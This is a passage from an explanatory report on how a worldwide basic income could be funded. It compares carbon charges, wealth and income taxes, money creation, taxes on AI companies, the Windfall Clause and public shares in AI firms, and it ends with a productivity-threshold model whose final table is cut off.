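This calculation counts the spending of the people who receive the money and leaves out the spending of the people who are taxed to provide it. If both groups spend the same share of an extra dollar, taking $100 from one and giving it to the other leaves total spending unchanged. Output rises only if the receivers spend more of it than the payers would have done:

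*extra output = net transfer × (receivers' c − payers' c) ÷ (1 − average c)*

At the study's own upper values, a $100 transfer leads payers to cut their spending by $82 and the poor to raise theirs by about $90. Total spending therefore rises by about $8, and multiplying that by 5.6 gives about $46 of extra output instead of roughly $1,000.

The values of *c* are uncertain too. Sumaila and colleagues cite studies of the 2008 American tax rebates, which found that households spent about 25 cents of each extra dollar, and up to 67 cents if they had no savings and could not borrow. Setting *c* at 0.25 for payers and for the average, and at 0.67 for receivers, gives $56 of extra output per $100. The very different assumptions lead to similar answers because a low *c* widens the gap between the groups but shrinks the multiplier.

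Only the net transfer counts in this formula, since someone who pays $1,200 in tax and receives $1,200 has no reason to spend more. If about half of the $41.6 trillion were a net transfer, as in the five-group example, output would rise by roughly 8 to 10 per cent in the study's terms, far below 130 per cent.

Even this smaller increase is possible only if there are idle workers and machines. If the 4.9 per cent of the labour force that the ILO expects to be unemployed in 2026 all found jobs and produced as much as the average worker, world output would rise by about 5 per cent. Giving underemployed people more work would add something, but higher demand alone could not more than double output in two years, the study's time horizon, because extra spending raises prices once firms have no spare capacity.

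Sumaila and colleagues concede that some economists think multipliers disappear in the long run. They reply that the short-term boost still has value, and that a basic income would keep providing it because the payments continue. But continuing payments would at best hold demand at its new level, not raise it again every year.

The case for an effect is stronger in a recession, when workers and machines are idle and poor households are short of cash. Trials have also found large multipliers in villages that received money from outside (see a later section), but a scheme funded by taxing the whole world would bring in no outside money. The economist David Castells-Quintana, in Science Media Centre Spain's *A basic income for the entire population could double global GDP* (2024), praised the study's global scope but called analyses of this kind at best "suggestive".

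The payment would therefore need real funding. Sumaila and colleagues estimate that a worldwide carbon tax could raise $2.3 trillion a year if fuel use did not fall. That is a third of their estimated cost of paying people below the poverty line and less than 6 per cent of their estimated cost of paying everyone.

### The cost of ending extreme poverty with targeted payments

Ending extreme poverty alone could cost less than a universal scheme, which gives most of its money to people who are not extremely poor. The minimum cost, in theory, is the poverty gap, the total amount by which poor people fall short of the poverty line. Someone living on $1.50 a day needs 65 cents more a day to reach a line of $2.15. Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, put the world's poverty gap in 2023 at 0.08 per cent of world output.

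No government can end poverty for that sum, because it does not know who needs the 65 cents. Surveys of living standards typically cover between one person in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Many programs instead use a proxy means test, which estimates a household's living standard from things an official can check, such as what its house is made of.

Sahoo and colleagues calculated the cost of using this kind of information to target payments. They used household surveys from 34 countries that are home to 76 per cent of the world's extremely poor people. For each country, they used 60 per cent of the households to train a statistical model that sets each household's payment from its observable features, and tested the payments on the other 40 per cent. They left out features that officials could not easily verify, such as income, and politically sensitive ones, such as ethnicity.

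Reducing extreme poverty from 13 per cent to 1 per cent in these countries would cost $211 billion a year, using the older line of $2.15 a day in 2017 PPP dollars. It would cost $52 billion if every household's needs were known perfectly. The extra $159 billion is due to targeting errors, mostly payments to people who are not poor or payments larger than poor people need to reach the line.

| Ways to cut extreme poverty in 34 countries ($2.15 line) | Yearly cost |
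|---|---|
| Exact top-ups, with perfect information (to 1%) | $52 billion |
| Payments that vary by household (to 1%) | $211 billion |
| One fixed payment per country for eligible households (to 1%) | about $290 billion |
| Same payment to everyone in a country, no larger than needed (to 1%) | about $370 billion |
| $2.15 a day to everyone | about $1,100 billion |

The fourth row is effectively a basic income, with a different amount in each country. It costs about 75 per cent more than the best targeted scheme, while paying everyone the full $2.15 costs more than five times as much. Most of the extra cost of a universal $2.15 payment therefore comes from paying more than most poor people need to reach the poverty line. In some of the poorest countries, where most people are below the line, the fourth-row payment costs little more than targeting.

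Costs rise steeply as a targeted scheme approaches zero poverty, because the last poor households are hard to distinguish from their better-off neighbours in the available data. Sahoo and colleagues find that ending extreme poverty completely would take something close to a basic income. The 1 per cent they leave in poverty would amount to tens of millions of people if that rate applied worldwide.

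Extending the results to the rest of the world gives an estimated cost of $304 billion a year to reduce extreme poverty to 1 per cent globally. That was 0.28 per cent of world output in 2023, somewhat more than the 0.21 per cent that rich countries gave in foreign aid that year. Sahoo and colleagues had reached a similar figure of roughly 0.3 per cent in 2025, with data from only 23 countries. The World Bank's newer, higher poverty line of $3.00 raises the cost in the 34 countries by 64 per cent, to $347 billion. Registering households and delivering the money would typically add only $1 to $3 per household and up to about 3 per cent of each payment.

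The $304 billion is less than a twentieth of the $7.1 trillion that Sumaila and colleagues calculated for people in poverty, but their scheme uses national poverty lines and would pay each poor person the whole poverty-line income, whatever that person already has. About three-quarters of the money would go to poor people in highly developed countries, few of whom live on less than $2.15 a day.

Targeting works less well as protection against job loss. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job still lives in the same house, so the prediction of a model that relies on housing would not change. Sahoo and colleagues point out that families often move in and out of extreme poverty, and that the model's predictions may become less accurate as conditions change. A universal payment would already be arriving when the worker lost her job, though at $2.15 a day it would replace very little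 of her salary.

### Why poor countries cannot fund it alone

The cost identity also applies to a single country. A payment of $30 a month costs 0.7 per cent of national output where output per head is $50,000, and 36 per cent where it is $1,000. In the poorer country, $100 a month would cost 120 per cent of national output.

A country with so little to tax cannot solve the problem by taxing the rich more. If the richest tenth receive 40 per cent of all income, funding the $30 payment would take nine-tenths of their income. Lower prices help more. If $12 buys there what $30 buys in the United States, a payment with the same purchasing power costs 14 per cent of output instead of 36 per cent, but few governments could raise even that much in new tax.

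The ILO estimates that a basic income set at national poverty lines would cost 50.3 per cent of output in sub-Saharan Africa. If half the population are children on half payments, each adult would receive about two-thirds of output per head. Governments cannot collect half of national output for one program when they also have to pay for schools, clinics and police forces. According to Ortiz and colleagues, however, a basic income that lifted everyone in low-income countries out of poverty would cost only 0.68 per cent of world output.

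Even the much cheaper targeted scheme is more than most of these countries could afford. Sahoo and colleagues find that it would cost an average of 16 per cent of output across their 34 countries. They cite research on 18 countries where tax revenue took the whole twentieth century to rise by 17 percentage points, from 8 to 25 per cent of output. They conclude that many of the 34 could pay a substantial part of the cost, but find it implausible that many could pay all of it.

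A broader ILO estimate supports the same conclusion. It covers essential health care and basic income security for children, mothers of newborns, older people, the unemployed and people with severe disabilities. In low-income countries, the funding gap for these protections equals 52.3 per cent of yearly output, according to Down To Earth's *Poor countries need $1.4 trillion annually for universal social protection*.

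Money from abroad solves the shortage of revenue but could make the scheme more expensive. Foreign aid averaged 7 per cent of output in the 34 countries in 2023, so a transfer of 16 per cent funded entirely from abroad would be more than twice as large. When a fund exchanges that many dollars for local currency, the currency may rise in value. If a dollar that used to buy 20 pesos buys only 16, a payment of 240 pesos costs $15 instead of $12. Sahoo and colleagues think this effect could be large enough to matter, although recipients' spending on imported goods would partly offset it.

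### How much growth a large payment needs

At today's level of output, the world could afford to pay everyone a poverty-line income, but not one large enough to replace wages in rich countries. Proposals for the larger payment therefore usually rely on AI making the world much richer.

If governments worldwide devoted 10 per cent of output to a basic income, paying $1,000 a month would require output per head of $120,000 a year in today's prices, about 7.9 times the current level. If output per head grows at an annual rate *g*, reaching that level would take ln(7.9) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. It would take less time if governments devoted a larger share of output to the payment.

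| Share of world output spent on $1,000 a month | Output per head must grow to | Years at 3% growth | Years at 10% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.9 times today's | 70 | 22 | 8 |
| 20% | 3.9 times | 46 | 14 | 5 |
| 40% | 2.0 times | 23 | 7 | 3 |

Even 3 per cent annual growth per person would be faster than the current world rate. The IMF projects that total output will grow by 2.6 per cent in 2026, with countries weighted at market exchange rates, and population growth takes up part of that. At 2 per cent growth per person, the first row would take 104 years. None of the IMF's projections, which run to 2031, come close to 10 per cent, let alone 30. AI may or may not be able to produce such rates, but a promise of $1,000 a month for everyone in the world within a decade or two depends on it, unless governments spend a far larger share of output.

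Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, predicts that AI and robots will allow a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. The phrase doesn't specify an amount, but the table's payment of $12,000 a year is below the American poverty line for a person living alone, so anything Americans would call a high income must be well above that.

Another claim is that AI could provide everyone with $10,000 a month. For the world's present population, that would cost $996 trillion a year, nearly eight times current world output. Paying for it with 10 per cent of output would require output per head to reach $1.2 million, about 79 times today's level. That would take 148 years if output per head grew at 3 per cent a year, 46 years at 10 per cent and 17 years at 30 per cent. Even if only the United States were covered, the payments would come to $120,000 per person a year, a third more than the country's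 current output of roughly $90,000 per person.

A small payment could buy a great deal if AI made goods much cheaper, but only if real output grew too. If all prices fell by 90 per cent, $1,000 would buy what $10,000 buys today, but people or machines would still have to produce as much as a $10,000 payment would require at today's prices. Prices would also fall unevenly. Clothes and legal advice might become almost free while land in central London stayed scarce, so a recipient who spends half the payment on rent would gain much less than the fall in average prices suggests.

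Growth does not by itself put any of the new output into a public fund. If output per head rose to eight times its present level and governments collected only 2 per cent of it for the payment, each person would get about $200 a month.

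## Where the money could come from

A payment of $30 a month to everyone in the world would cost about $3.0 trillion a year. Each $100 billion from a tax or a public shareholding would give 8.3 billion people about $12 a year each, or $1 a month. The largest sources of revenue in the table are fossil fuels and the incomes of the world's richest tenth, who include much of the middle class in rich countries. AI companies are still too small to fund more than a few dollars a year per person.

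| Source | Base | Rate | Yield a year | Per person a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on fossil fuel extraction | 36.3 billion tonnes of CO2 | $135 a tonne | $4.9 trillion | $590 |
| Minimum tax on billionaires | $21.5 trillion of wealth | 2%, less tax already paid | $365 billion | $44 |
| Wealth tax on the richest 0.5% | Household wealth | Spain's rates | $2.1 trillion | $253 |
| Global resources dividend | Natural resources | Enough to raise 1% of world output | $1.3 trillion | $152 |
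| Income tax on the richest tenth | $64 trillion of income | 35% to 45% | $25.2 trillion | $3,030 |
| Financial transactions tax | About $1,600 trillion of trades | 0.1% | $1.6 trillion | $192 |
| Money creation without inflation* | $25 trillion of central-bank money | 2.6% growth | $660 billion | $79 |
| Tax on AI companies' revenue* | $500 billion | 3% | $15 billion | $1.80 |
| Higher capital gains tax* | $1 trillion of gains from AI | 10 percentage points more | $100 billion | $12 |
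| Windfall Clause* | A company's profit above 1% of world output | 20% | Nothing yet | $0 |
| 5% stake in OpenAI* | $1 trillion valuation | 4% yearly payout | $2 billion | $0.24 |

*The base, the rate or both are round numbers chosen for illustration.

Most of these revenue estimates assume that nobody changes their behaviour to avoid the tax. Adding them up would also overstate the total, because several of the taxes fall on the same money. For example, a charge on oil lowers the value of oil shares, so a wealth tax raises less from the people who own them.

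### A charge on fossil fuels

Equal Right's main source of funding is a charge on coal, oil and gas where companies extract them. In *Climate Justice Without Borders*, Bannister and Garcia (2023) propose a world body that would license all extraction and charge $135 for each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) the fuel will release. They estimate 36.3 billion tonnes a year, so the charge would raise $4.9 trillion annually, or $49 a month per person. Equal Right promises only "at least $30" a month because its model spends part of the money on other things.

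| First year of the charge | $ trillion | $ per person a month |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (36.3 billion × $135) | 4.90 | 49.2 |
| Compensation to countries that leave fuel in the ground | −0.36 | −3.6 |
| 5% of the rest, saved in an investment fund | −0.23 | −2.3 |
| Climate grants | −1.00 | −10.0 |
| 6% of what remains, for public services' energy bills | −0.20 | −2.0 |
| Left for the payment | 3.11 | 31.3 |

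Administration costs reduce this to the model's figure of $31. The carbon tax that Sumaila and colleagues costed would raise $2.3 trillion, less than half as much, because its rate is lower, at $50 to $100 a tonne according to UBC.

Collecting the charge would be fairly simple, since about 100 companies extract 72 per cent of the world's fossil fuel. But those companies would pass most of the cost on to their customers. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of CO2, so a charge of $135 a tonne would add about 31 cents a litre. Bannister and Garcia estimate that higher prices would cost people in rich countries an average of $81 a month, leaving them $50 worse off after the payment. People in low-income countries would pay $8 more a month and end up $23 better off.

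If the charge and the shrinking number of licences reduce fossil fuel use, they also reduce the revenue. The model cuts extraction by about 10 per cent a year. A constant charge of $135 a tonne would soon bring in too little money, so the model raises the charge steeply.

| Year | CO2, billion tonnes | Revenue at $135 | Per person a month at $135 | Charge in the model | Revenue in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
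| 2025 | 36.3 | $4.9 trillion | $49 | $135 | $4.9 trillion |
| 2030 | 21.4 | $2.9 trillion | $29 | $288 | $6.2 trillion |
| 2040 | 7.5 | $1.0 trillion | $10 | $1,317 | $9.8 trillion |
| 2050 | 2.6 | $0.35 trillion | $3.50 | $6,014 | $15.6 trillion |
| 2060 | 0.9 | $0.12 trillion | $1.20 | $14,300 | $12.9 trillion |

(The monthly amounts use today's population and leave out the deductions.)

The increases in the charge are based on research which found that a 10 per cent rise in energy prices reduces demand by 6.1 per cent in the long run, so a 10 per cent cut in supply supports a price rise of 16.4 per cent. With extraction falling and the charge rising at these rates each year, revenue grows by 4.8 per cent a year (0.90 × 1.164 = 1.048) until 2056, when it reaches nearly $20 trillion. After that, the charge reaches a ceiling and revenue falls with extraction.

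Demand probably would not respond in the same way to such high prices. At $6,014 a tonne, the charge on a litre of petrol is about $14. Suppose drivers have good electric cars by then, and a 10 per cent price rise reduces sales by 15 per cent. A 10 per cent cut in supply would then support a price rise of only 6.7 per cent, and revenue would shrink by 4 per cent a year instead of growing. The research also measured responses to the whole price of energy, but the charge is at first only part of that price. Bannister and Garcia concede that extreme prices could stop people buying fuel at all and reduce revenue in ways they cannot model.

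They propose to make up for the eventual loss of revenue with the investment fund. It would receive 5 per cent of the money in the first year, 2 percentage points more each year, and all of it from 2073. They assume that it would earn 3.62 per cent a year above inflation, like Norway's sovereign wealth fund. In *A Sustainable Global Universal Basic Income Can Be Done. Here Is How*, Equal Right's campaigns director, Patrick Brown, admits that a payment funded by carbon and wealth faces a "cliff edge" as both shrink, but expects the fund to sustain itself within about 20 years. Judging by the group's own model, it would take longer. In 2050, after 25 years, the fund holds $81.4 trillion and earns $2.9 trillion. After the $1 trillion of climate grants, that would give each person alive today about $20 a month. The payment in the model is $71, and the rest still comes from selling licences to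 extract fossil fuel. Brown suggests that rich countries could shorten the wait by giving the fund some capital at the start.

Raising more money for the payment would also mean emitting more CO2. Bannister and Garcia find that cutting fossil fuel extraction by 5 per cent a year would raise far more than cutting it by 15 per cent, but would use 191 per cent of the carbon budget, the amount of CO2 the world can still emit with a good chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. The 15 per cent cut would be safer for the climate, but the payment would never become large enough to end extreme poverty.

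Delay makes this conflict worse. The budget was 380 billion tonnes at the start of 2023, and four years at 36.3 billion tonnes would leave about 235 billion. If extraction starts at 36.3 billion tonnes and falls by a constant percentage each year, the total extracted from then on is 36.3 billion divided by that percentage. Staying within 235 billion tonnes therefore requires cuts of about 15 per cent a year, the rate at which the model no longer ends extreme poverty.

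### Taxes on large fortunes

Very rich people pay little tax relative to their wealth because much of their gain comes from rising share values, and income tax is not due on that gain until they sell. Zucman (2024), in *A blueprint for a coordinated minimum effective taxation standard*, estimates that billionaires' personal taxes equal about 0.3 per cent of their wealth each year. The report, which Brazil commissioned while it chaired the G20 group of large economies, proposes a minimum of 2 per cent. Someone with $10 billion would owe at least $200 million a year, so if they already paid $30 million in income tax, they would owe another $170 million.

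Zucman estimated that the tax would raise $200 billion to $250 billion a year from about 3,000 people, or $24 to $30 for each person in the world. Extending the tax to everyone with more than $100 million would add $100 billion to $140 billion.

Billionaires have become much richer relative to the world economy. *J'ai une bonne nouvelle à vous annoncer* (Zucman, 2026) puts the wealth of the richest 0.0001 per cent of households at 17 per cent of world output, up from 3 per cent in 1987. At market exchange rates, that is about $21.5 trillion. If billionaires still pay 0.3 per cent of their wealth in tax each year, raising that to 2 per cent would bring in another 1.7 per cent of $21.5 trillion, or $365 billion a year. This is about an eighth of the cost of $30 a month for everyone, but more than the $304 billion a year that Sahoo and colleagues estimate it would take to reduce extreme poverty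 to 1 per cent with targeted payments.

Unlike the fossil fuel charge, the tax would probably not shrink its own base. Zucman reports that the largest fortunes have earned about 7.5 per cent a year above inflation over four decades. At that rate, they would still earn about 5.5 per cent after a 2 per cent tax, enough to double in about 13 years if the owners reinvested everything.

In *Why and How Should the Richest Be Taxed?*, the economist Xavier Timbeau (2026) objects that wealth is a poor guide to an individual's income, and that the tax would reward owners for hiding what their companies are worth. A private company gets a visible price when it sells shares to new investors or joins a stock exchange, so an owner who avoids both can report a low value. Timbeau would instead tax all capital gains when the owner sells an asset, gives it away or dies. A sale sets a price, which solves the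 valuation problem, but the money might arrive decades later, and a monthly payment needs steady revenue. Zucman prefers a yearly wealth tax because the richest people cannot postpone it, and because he thinks they can manipulate their income more easily than their wealth.

A billionaire could also move to a country that does not apply the tax. Zucman proposes stronger exit taxes, which people pay when they leave a country, and a rule letting participating countries collect the tax that other countries fail to collect. Governments would apply the standard through their own laws, so funding a worldwide payment would require a further agreement to share the revenue.

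Taxing millions of households instead of 3,000 raises far more. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, estimates that a tax like Spain's on the richest 0.5 per cent of households would raise $2.1 trillion a year worldwide, according to Truthout's *World Could Raise $2.1 Trillion Annually by Adopting Spain’s Wealth Tax* (2024). Equal Right's wealth tax, with rates from 1 to 8 per cent on multimillionaires and billionaires, would fund payments of $22 a month per person, which implies $2.2 trillion a year. But the largest fortunes have typically earned 7.5 per cent a year, so an 8 per cent tax would gradually shrink them and raise less from them over time.

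Boursorama's *Gabriel Zucman prône un impôt pour régulariser les "impayés" des milliardaires* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Zucman proposed a further tax to recover what he calls billionaires' "unpaid" taxes, in a manifesto that about a hundred public figures support. Unpaid taxes from past years are a limited sum, so collecting them could help start an investment fund but could not support a permanent payment alone.

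### A global resources dividend

In the 1990s, Thomas Pogge, a philosopher at Yale University, proposed a broader charge on natural resources. Countries would keep control of the oil, minerals and other resources in their territory but pay a small part of the value of whatever they used or sold. Pogge argues that everyone has a claim on the planet's limited resources, so those who use a lot should compensate those who use very little. In *Eradicating Systemic Poverty* (2001), he suggested raising about 1 per cent of world output.

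One per cent is now about $1.3 trillion, or $152 a year for each person. This is a revenue target, so the rate depends on what the charge covers. The world uses roughly 100 million barrels of oil a day, so raising the whole amount from oil alone would require a charge of about $35 a barrel. Equal Right's charge would be higher, at about $58 a barrel, based on the roughly 0.43 tonnes of CO2 released by burning a barrel. Collecting both in full would cost $93 a barrel, 60 per cent more than Equal Right's charge alone, so the two yields in the table are partly alternatives.

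Pogge meant the money to help the world's poor meet their basic needs, not to give everyone the same amount. Dividing $1.3 trillion among the poorest tenth of the world's people would give each of them about $127 a month, compared with less than $13 a month if it were divided among everyone.

A resources dividend is likely to last longer than a charge on fossil fuels, because the world will still need copper, lithium and other minerals after it stops burning coal. However, countries that depend on resource exports, some of them poor, might lose sales or have to accept lower prices.

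### An income tax on the richest tenth

Frankman calculated how much a tax on high incomes could raise. His tax rates and the 1993 income shares he used can be applied to today's world output.

| Group | Share of world income | Tax rate | Yield, share of world income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 9.5% | 45% | 4.3% |
| Next 4% | 24.2% | 40% | 9.7% |
| Next 5% | 17.1% | 35% | 6.0% |
| Total | 50.8% | 39% on average | 19.9% |

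With world output at $126.3 trillion, 19.9 per cent is $25.2 trillion, enough to pay each person about $250 a month. Frankman chose the tax rates simply to reach the total he needed. A smaller payment needs much lower rates. Paying each person $30 a month costs 2.4 per cent of world output, so the richest tenth would pay an average of 4.7 per cent of their income (2.4 ÷ 50.8). For $100 a month, they would pay 15.5 per cent.

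This is the only source in the table that could fund a large payment, but the calculation overstates what a realistic tax would raise because it applies each rate to a person's whole income. If the richest tenth began at $30,000 a year, someone earning $30,100 would pay more than $10,500 and be left with far less than someone earning $29,900. Actual income taxes avoid this by charging the higher rate only on income above the threshold. If only half of the group's income were above the threshold, the same rates would raise half as much.

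The new tax would also come on top of existing ones. A nurse or an electrician in a rich country can belong to the world's richest tenth, and someone who already pays 30 cents on each extra dollar would pay 65 cents under Frankman's lowest rate. The top American tax rate was even higher during the 1950s, at 91 per cent, but it applied only to the very highest incomes.

Frankman thinks the rich have even more income than his figures show, which would allow lower tax rates. Rich people seldom answer household surveys. He notes that the Gini coefficient for American wealth was 0.69 in a survey of ordinary households and 0.84 a year later in a survey that deliberately included more rich ones. But income that people can hide from a survey may also be hard for a tax office to find.

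### A tax on financial trades

A financial transactions tax takes a small part of the value of each trade in shares, bonds, currencies or other financial contracts. Brown estimates that a 0.1 per cent tax, or $1 on a trade of $1,000, would raise enough to pay everyone $16 a month. That is about $1.6 trillion a year, which implies taxable trades of $1,600 trillion a year, or more than twelve times world output.

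Trading volume is so large because banks and funds buy and sell the same assets many times for tiny gains. A firm that expects to earn 20 cents on a $1,000 trade will not trade if the tax is $1. If three-quarters of trading stopped, the payment would fall from $16 a month to $4. Trading can also move abroad. When Sweden taxed share trades in the 1980s, much of the trading moved to London. A worldwide tax would prevent such moves, but firms would still stop making trades that the tax made unprofitable.

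Equal Right's three main sources would together pay about $68 a month: $30 from fossil fuels, $22 from wealth and $16 from financial trades. Even if all the fossil fuel revenue went to the payment, the total would be $87. Equal Right gives a range of $30 to more than $100, so the upper end depends on other sources, such as taxes on land, mining and AI. Brown mentions these taxes but doesn't estimate how much they would raise.

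### Creating the money

Central banks can create money, so a government or a world institution could in principle fund the payment without taxing anyone. Kooistra's plan for a special currency was an early version of this idea. The usual objection is that new money doesn't produce new goods. If people have more to spend but shops have no more to sell, prices rise, and everyone who holds cash or lives on a fixed income pays for the scheme because their money buys less.

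Central banks can create some money without raising prices, because people in a growing economy want to hold more of it. Suppose central-bank money, which consists of banknotes and the deposits that commercial banks keep at the central bank, equals a fifth of world output, or $25 trillion. If output grows by 2.6 per cent a year and people want to hold money in the same proportion to their spending, central banks can add about $660 billion a year in this way, enough to pay each person $79. However, central banks already create money as economies grow and pass much of the profit to their governments, which would lose that income.

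Paying $30 a month entirely with new money would increase the $25 trillion by about 12 per cent in the first year. If it kept growing at that rate while output grew at 2.6 per cent, prices would eventually rise by about 9 per cent a year.

Supporters reply that the economy may have room for more spending. If AI allowed firms to produce 10 per cent more each year while wages and spending grew by only 3 per cent, goods would go unsold, and new money could help people buy them without causing inflation. This holds as long as the gap exists, but an oil shock or a crop failure, for example, can close it. The central bank would then have to stop creating money while people still relied on the payment. A scheme funded this way therefore needs taxes that can replace the new money when inflation rises.

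A global version also needs a currency. Frankman considered a single world currency essential to his plan. Without one, countries whose currencies people accept worldwide, above all the United States, would have to create most of the money and bear most of the political risk.

### Taxing AI companies and their owners

Taxing the companies whose products replace workers would cover little of the cost of a global payment, because their revenue is small by comparison. Their exact total is unknown, since companies such as Google and Microsoft sell AI together with advertising, software and other services, but $500 billion is probably a high estimate for sales of AI models and services in 2026. Paying everyone $30 a month would cost six times as much. If a fifth of the revenue were profit, governments could take all $100 billion of it and pay each person $1 a month.

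A 30 per cent tax on AI companies' profits would raise $3.0 trillion a year only if those profits reached about $10 trillion. That is 8 per cent of world output, or about 15 per cent of everything the world's workers earn. Such profits are conceivable only if AI takes over a large part of paid work, which is also when people would most need the payment. Revenue from the tax could therefore grow as the need grows, but it cannot fund a global basic income before AI has taken over that work.

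Amodei has suggested taxing AI companies, including his own, Anthropic. The blog post *UBI* (2025) describes an interview in which he raised the idea of a "token tax", named after the small pieces of text that AI models process. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments could fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax. He gave no tax rates or revenue estimates. He would start with other measures, such as wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. At about the same time, Anthropic announced a $200 million commitment but gave few details (Fortune, 2026). Divided among the world's population, that would be about 2 cents per person.

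A 3 per cent tax on $500 billion of revenue would raise $15 billion, or $1.80 per person a year. Such a tax is hard to avoid, because a company cannot easily hide its sales, but the amount due does not depend on the company's costs. A company with $100 of revenue and $95 of costs would lose $3 of its $5 profit, while one with the same revenue and $40 of costs would lose $3 of its $60 profit. A tax on profits treats the two more evenly but gives companies a reason to report profits in countries with low taxes.

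Much of the gain from AI may also go to its users. In the earlier example, the insurer that replaced its Manila call centre gained more than twice what it paid the AI company, which also had computers and electricity to pay for. A tax on AI companies alone would miss the insurer's gain.

A higher capital gains tax would reach the shareholders of both companies. Suppose AI raises the value of the world's shares by $10 trillion in a year, and owners sell enough to collect a tenth of that gain. Adding 10 percentage points to the tax rate would then raise $100 billion, or $12 per person. The other nine-tenths would remain untaxed until the owners sold, and in the United States that gain is generally never subject to income tax if they keep the shares until they die. Timbeau's proposal to tax gains at death would end that exemption.

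### The Windfall Clause

A company could also promise part of its future profits before it earns them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies commit to donating a significant share of any profits that amount to a substantial fraction of world output. The promise costs a company almost nothing today, because the company will probably never earn that much, and making it may win goodwill from the public and employees. Companies would also find it easier to agree now, while nobody knows which of them will succeed, than after one has become immensely rich.

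Suppose a company promises to pay out a fifth of any annual profit above 1 per cent of world output. That threshold is now about $1.3 trillion, several times what any company has ever earned in a year, so the company would owe nothing. If its profit reached 2 per cent of world output, it would owe about $250 billion a year, or $2.50 a month per person. At 10 per cent, it would owe $2.3 trillion a year, or $23 a month per person.

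If the company's profits reached 10 per cent of world output, it would be more powerful than most governments and might be difficult to hold to its promise. It could also move its profits to a subsidiary that never signed, or lose business to competitors that made no promise. And if twenty companies each earned half of 1 per cent of world output, their combined profits would be just as large, but none would owe anything. A clause that counted the whole industry's profits would solve this problem, although each company's obligation would then depend on its competitors' success.

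### Public shares in AI companies

Governments could also own part of the AI companies. *‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini says we’re headed for universal basic income* (Ma, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI has discussed giving up a 5 per cent stake so that the public can share in the gains from AI. Under Altman's proposal, other AI companies would provide similar stakes, but it is unclear whether they are willing.

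The yearly payment from such a stake is:

*valuation × share owned × yearly payout ÷ number of people*

At a round valuation of $1 trillion, 5 per cent of OpenAI is worth $50 billion. A fund that paid out 4 per cent of this each year would distribute $2 billion, or 24 cents per person. At a valuation of $2 trillion, the payment would be 48 cents. To pay everyone $30 a month from this stake alone, OpenAI would have to be worth about $1,500 trillion, or twelve times the world's yearly output.

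Owning a larger share of more companies would raise more money. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Robert Reich, the former US labour secretary, mentions a fund that would own half of all AI shares. If all AI companies were worth a total of $20 trillion, a 4 per cent payout from half of them would give each person $48 a year, or $4 a month. At the same payout rate, a fund would need about $75 trillion to pay $30 a month, whatever it owned. That rate is slightly higher than the 3.62 per cent that Bannister and Garcia give for the long-run return on Norway's fund after inflation, so a fund that did no better than Norway's would slowly lose value.

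The economist Nouriel Roubini regards taxes and public ownership as two ways to the same end, with the government either taxing the winners from AI afterwards or taking a share of the companies beforehand. In practice they work differently. A company that reinvests all its earnings may owe little profit tax for years, while its shares, including the public's, become more valuable. But if the company pays no dividend, a public fund has to sell some of its shares to pay people, and if the AI boom ends badly, the stake may collapse in value. A government that depends on the shares also has a financial reason to regulate the company leniently.

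Knight reports that Altman now favours giving people a stake in what AI produces, through public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", over cash payments alone. If the payout from 5 per cent of OpenAI went only to Americans, each would get about $6 a year at the $1 trillion valuation, and people in other countries, including the call-centre worker in Manila, would get nothing.

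## What economic models say about paying for it from automated production

Taxes on AI companies or a stake in OpenAI would currently pay each person in the world only a few dollars a year. But AI could raise the income of everyone who owns machines, data centres or businesses that use it, and economists have modelled whether that income could fund a basic income. In these models, the answer depends as much on taxation and ownership as on what AI can do, and a country that taxes companies heavily when others don't may drive them away. None of the models includes a payment to everyone in the world.

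### How productive AI would have to be

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) calculates how productive AI must become before income from automated production could fund a transfer of 11 per cent of American output, or $12,000 a year for each adult.

The model divides all work into tasks. Capital, meaning machines and software, does a fixed share of them and people do the rest. AI makes capital more productive at its own tasks but takes over no others, and no new kinds of work appear. One task is a poor substitute for another. For example, a hospital that reads X-rays a hundred times faster still needs nurses. The government takes a share of the income from automated capital, after running costs, and spends all of it on the transfer. The lowest productivity at which this works is:

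*γ = ( b ÷ [ Θ × (1 − c) × α^(1/σ) × (A × κ)^(1 − 1/σ) ] )^σ*

| Symbol | Meaning | American value |
|---|---|---|
| γ | Productivity of automated tasks, where 1 is automation before AI | To be calculated |
| b | Transfer as a share of output | 0.11 |
| Θ | Public capture | 0.145 |
| c | Share of AI income spent on computing, energy, safety and compliance | 0.60 |
| α | Share of tasks that machines can do | 0.42 |
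| σ | How easily one task replaces another (below 1 means poorly) | 0.66 |
| A | General level of productivity | 1.07 |
| κ | Capital stock divided by yearly output | 3.28 |

The value of κ is the share of output the economy saves (22 per cent) divided by the sum of the yearly rates at which productivity grows (1.1 per cent) and capital wears out (5.6 per cent), which gives 0.22 ÷ (0.011 + 0.056), or about 3.3.

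With these values, the terms containing α, A and κ multiply to 0.141, so automated capital earns about 14 per cent of output when γ is 1. The government gets 14.5 per cent of the 40 per cent of this income left after running costs, or 5.8 cents per dollar. Dividing 0.11 by (0.058 × 0.141) gives about 13.5, and raising that to the power of 0.66 gives 5.6, so AI would have to make automated tasks about 5.6 times as productive as they are with today's automation. Other plausible running costs give thresholds from 4.8 to 7.6.

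If public capture were 33 per cent, the threshold would be 3.2. Further increases in capture lower the threshold less, and even 100 per cent capture lowers it only to about 1.6. Nayebi also puts other countries' corporate tax rates into the American calculation, which gives 3.5 for Japan, 4.2 for Norway and 7.7 for the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates figure excludes the income Abu Dhabi's government earns from its investment funds.

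A transfer of a different size multiplies the threshold by (b ÷ 0.11)^0.66. The table also shows the income that automated capital would have to earn, which is the transfer divided by the government's share of each dollar earned.

| Transfer, share of output | Threshold at 14.5% capture | Capital income needed | Threshold at 33% capture | Capital income needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
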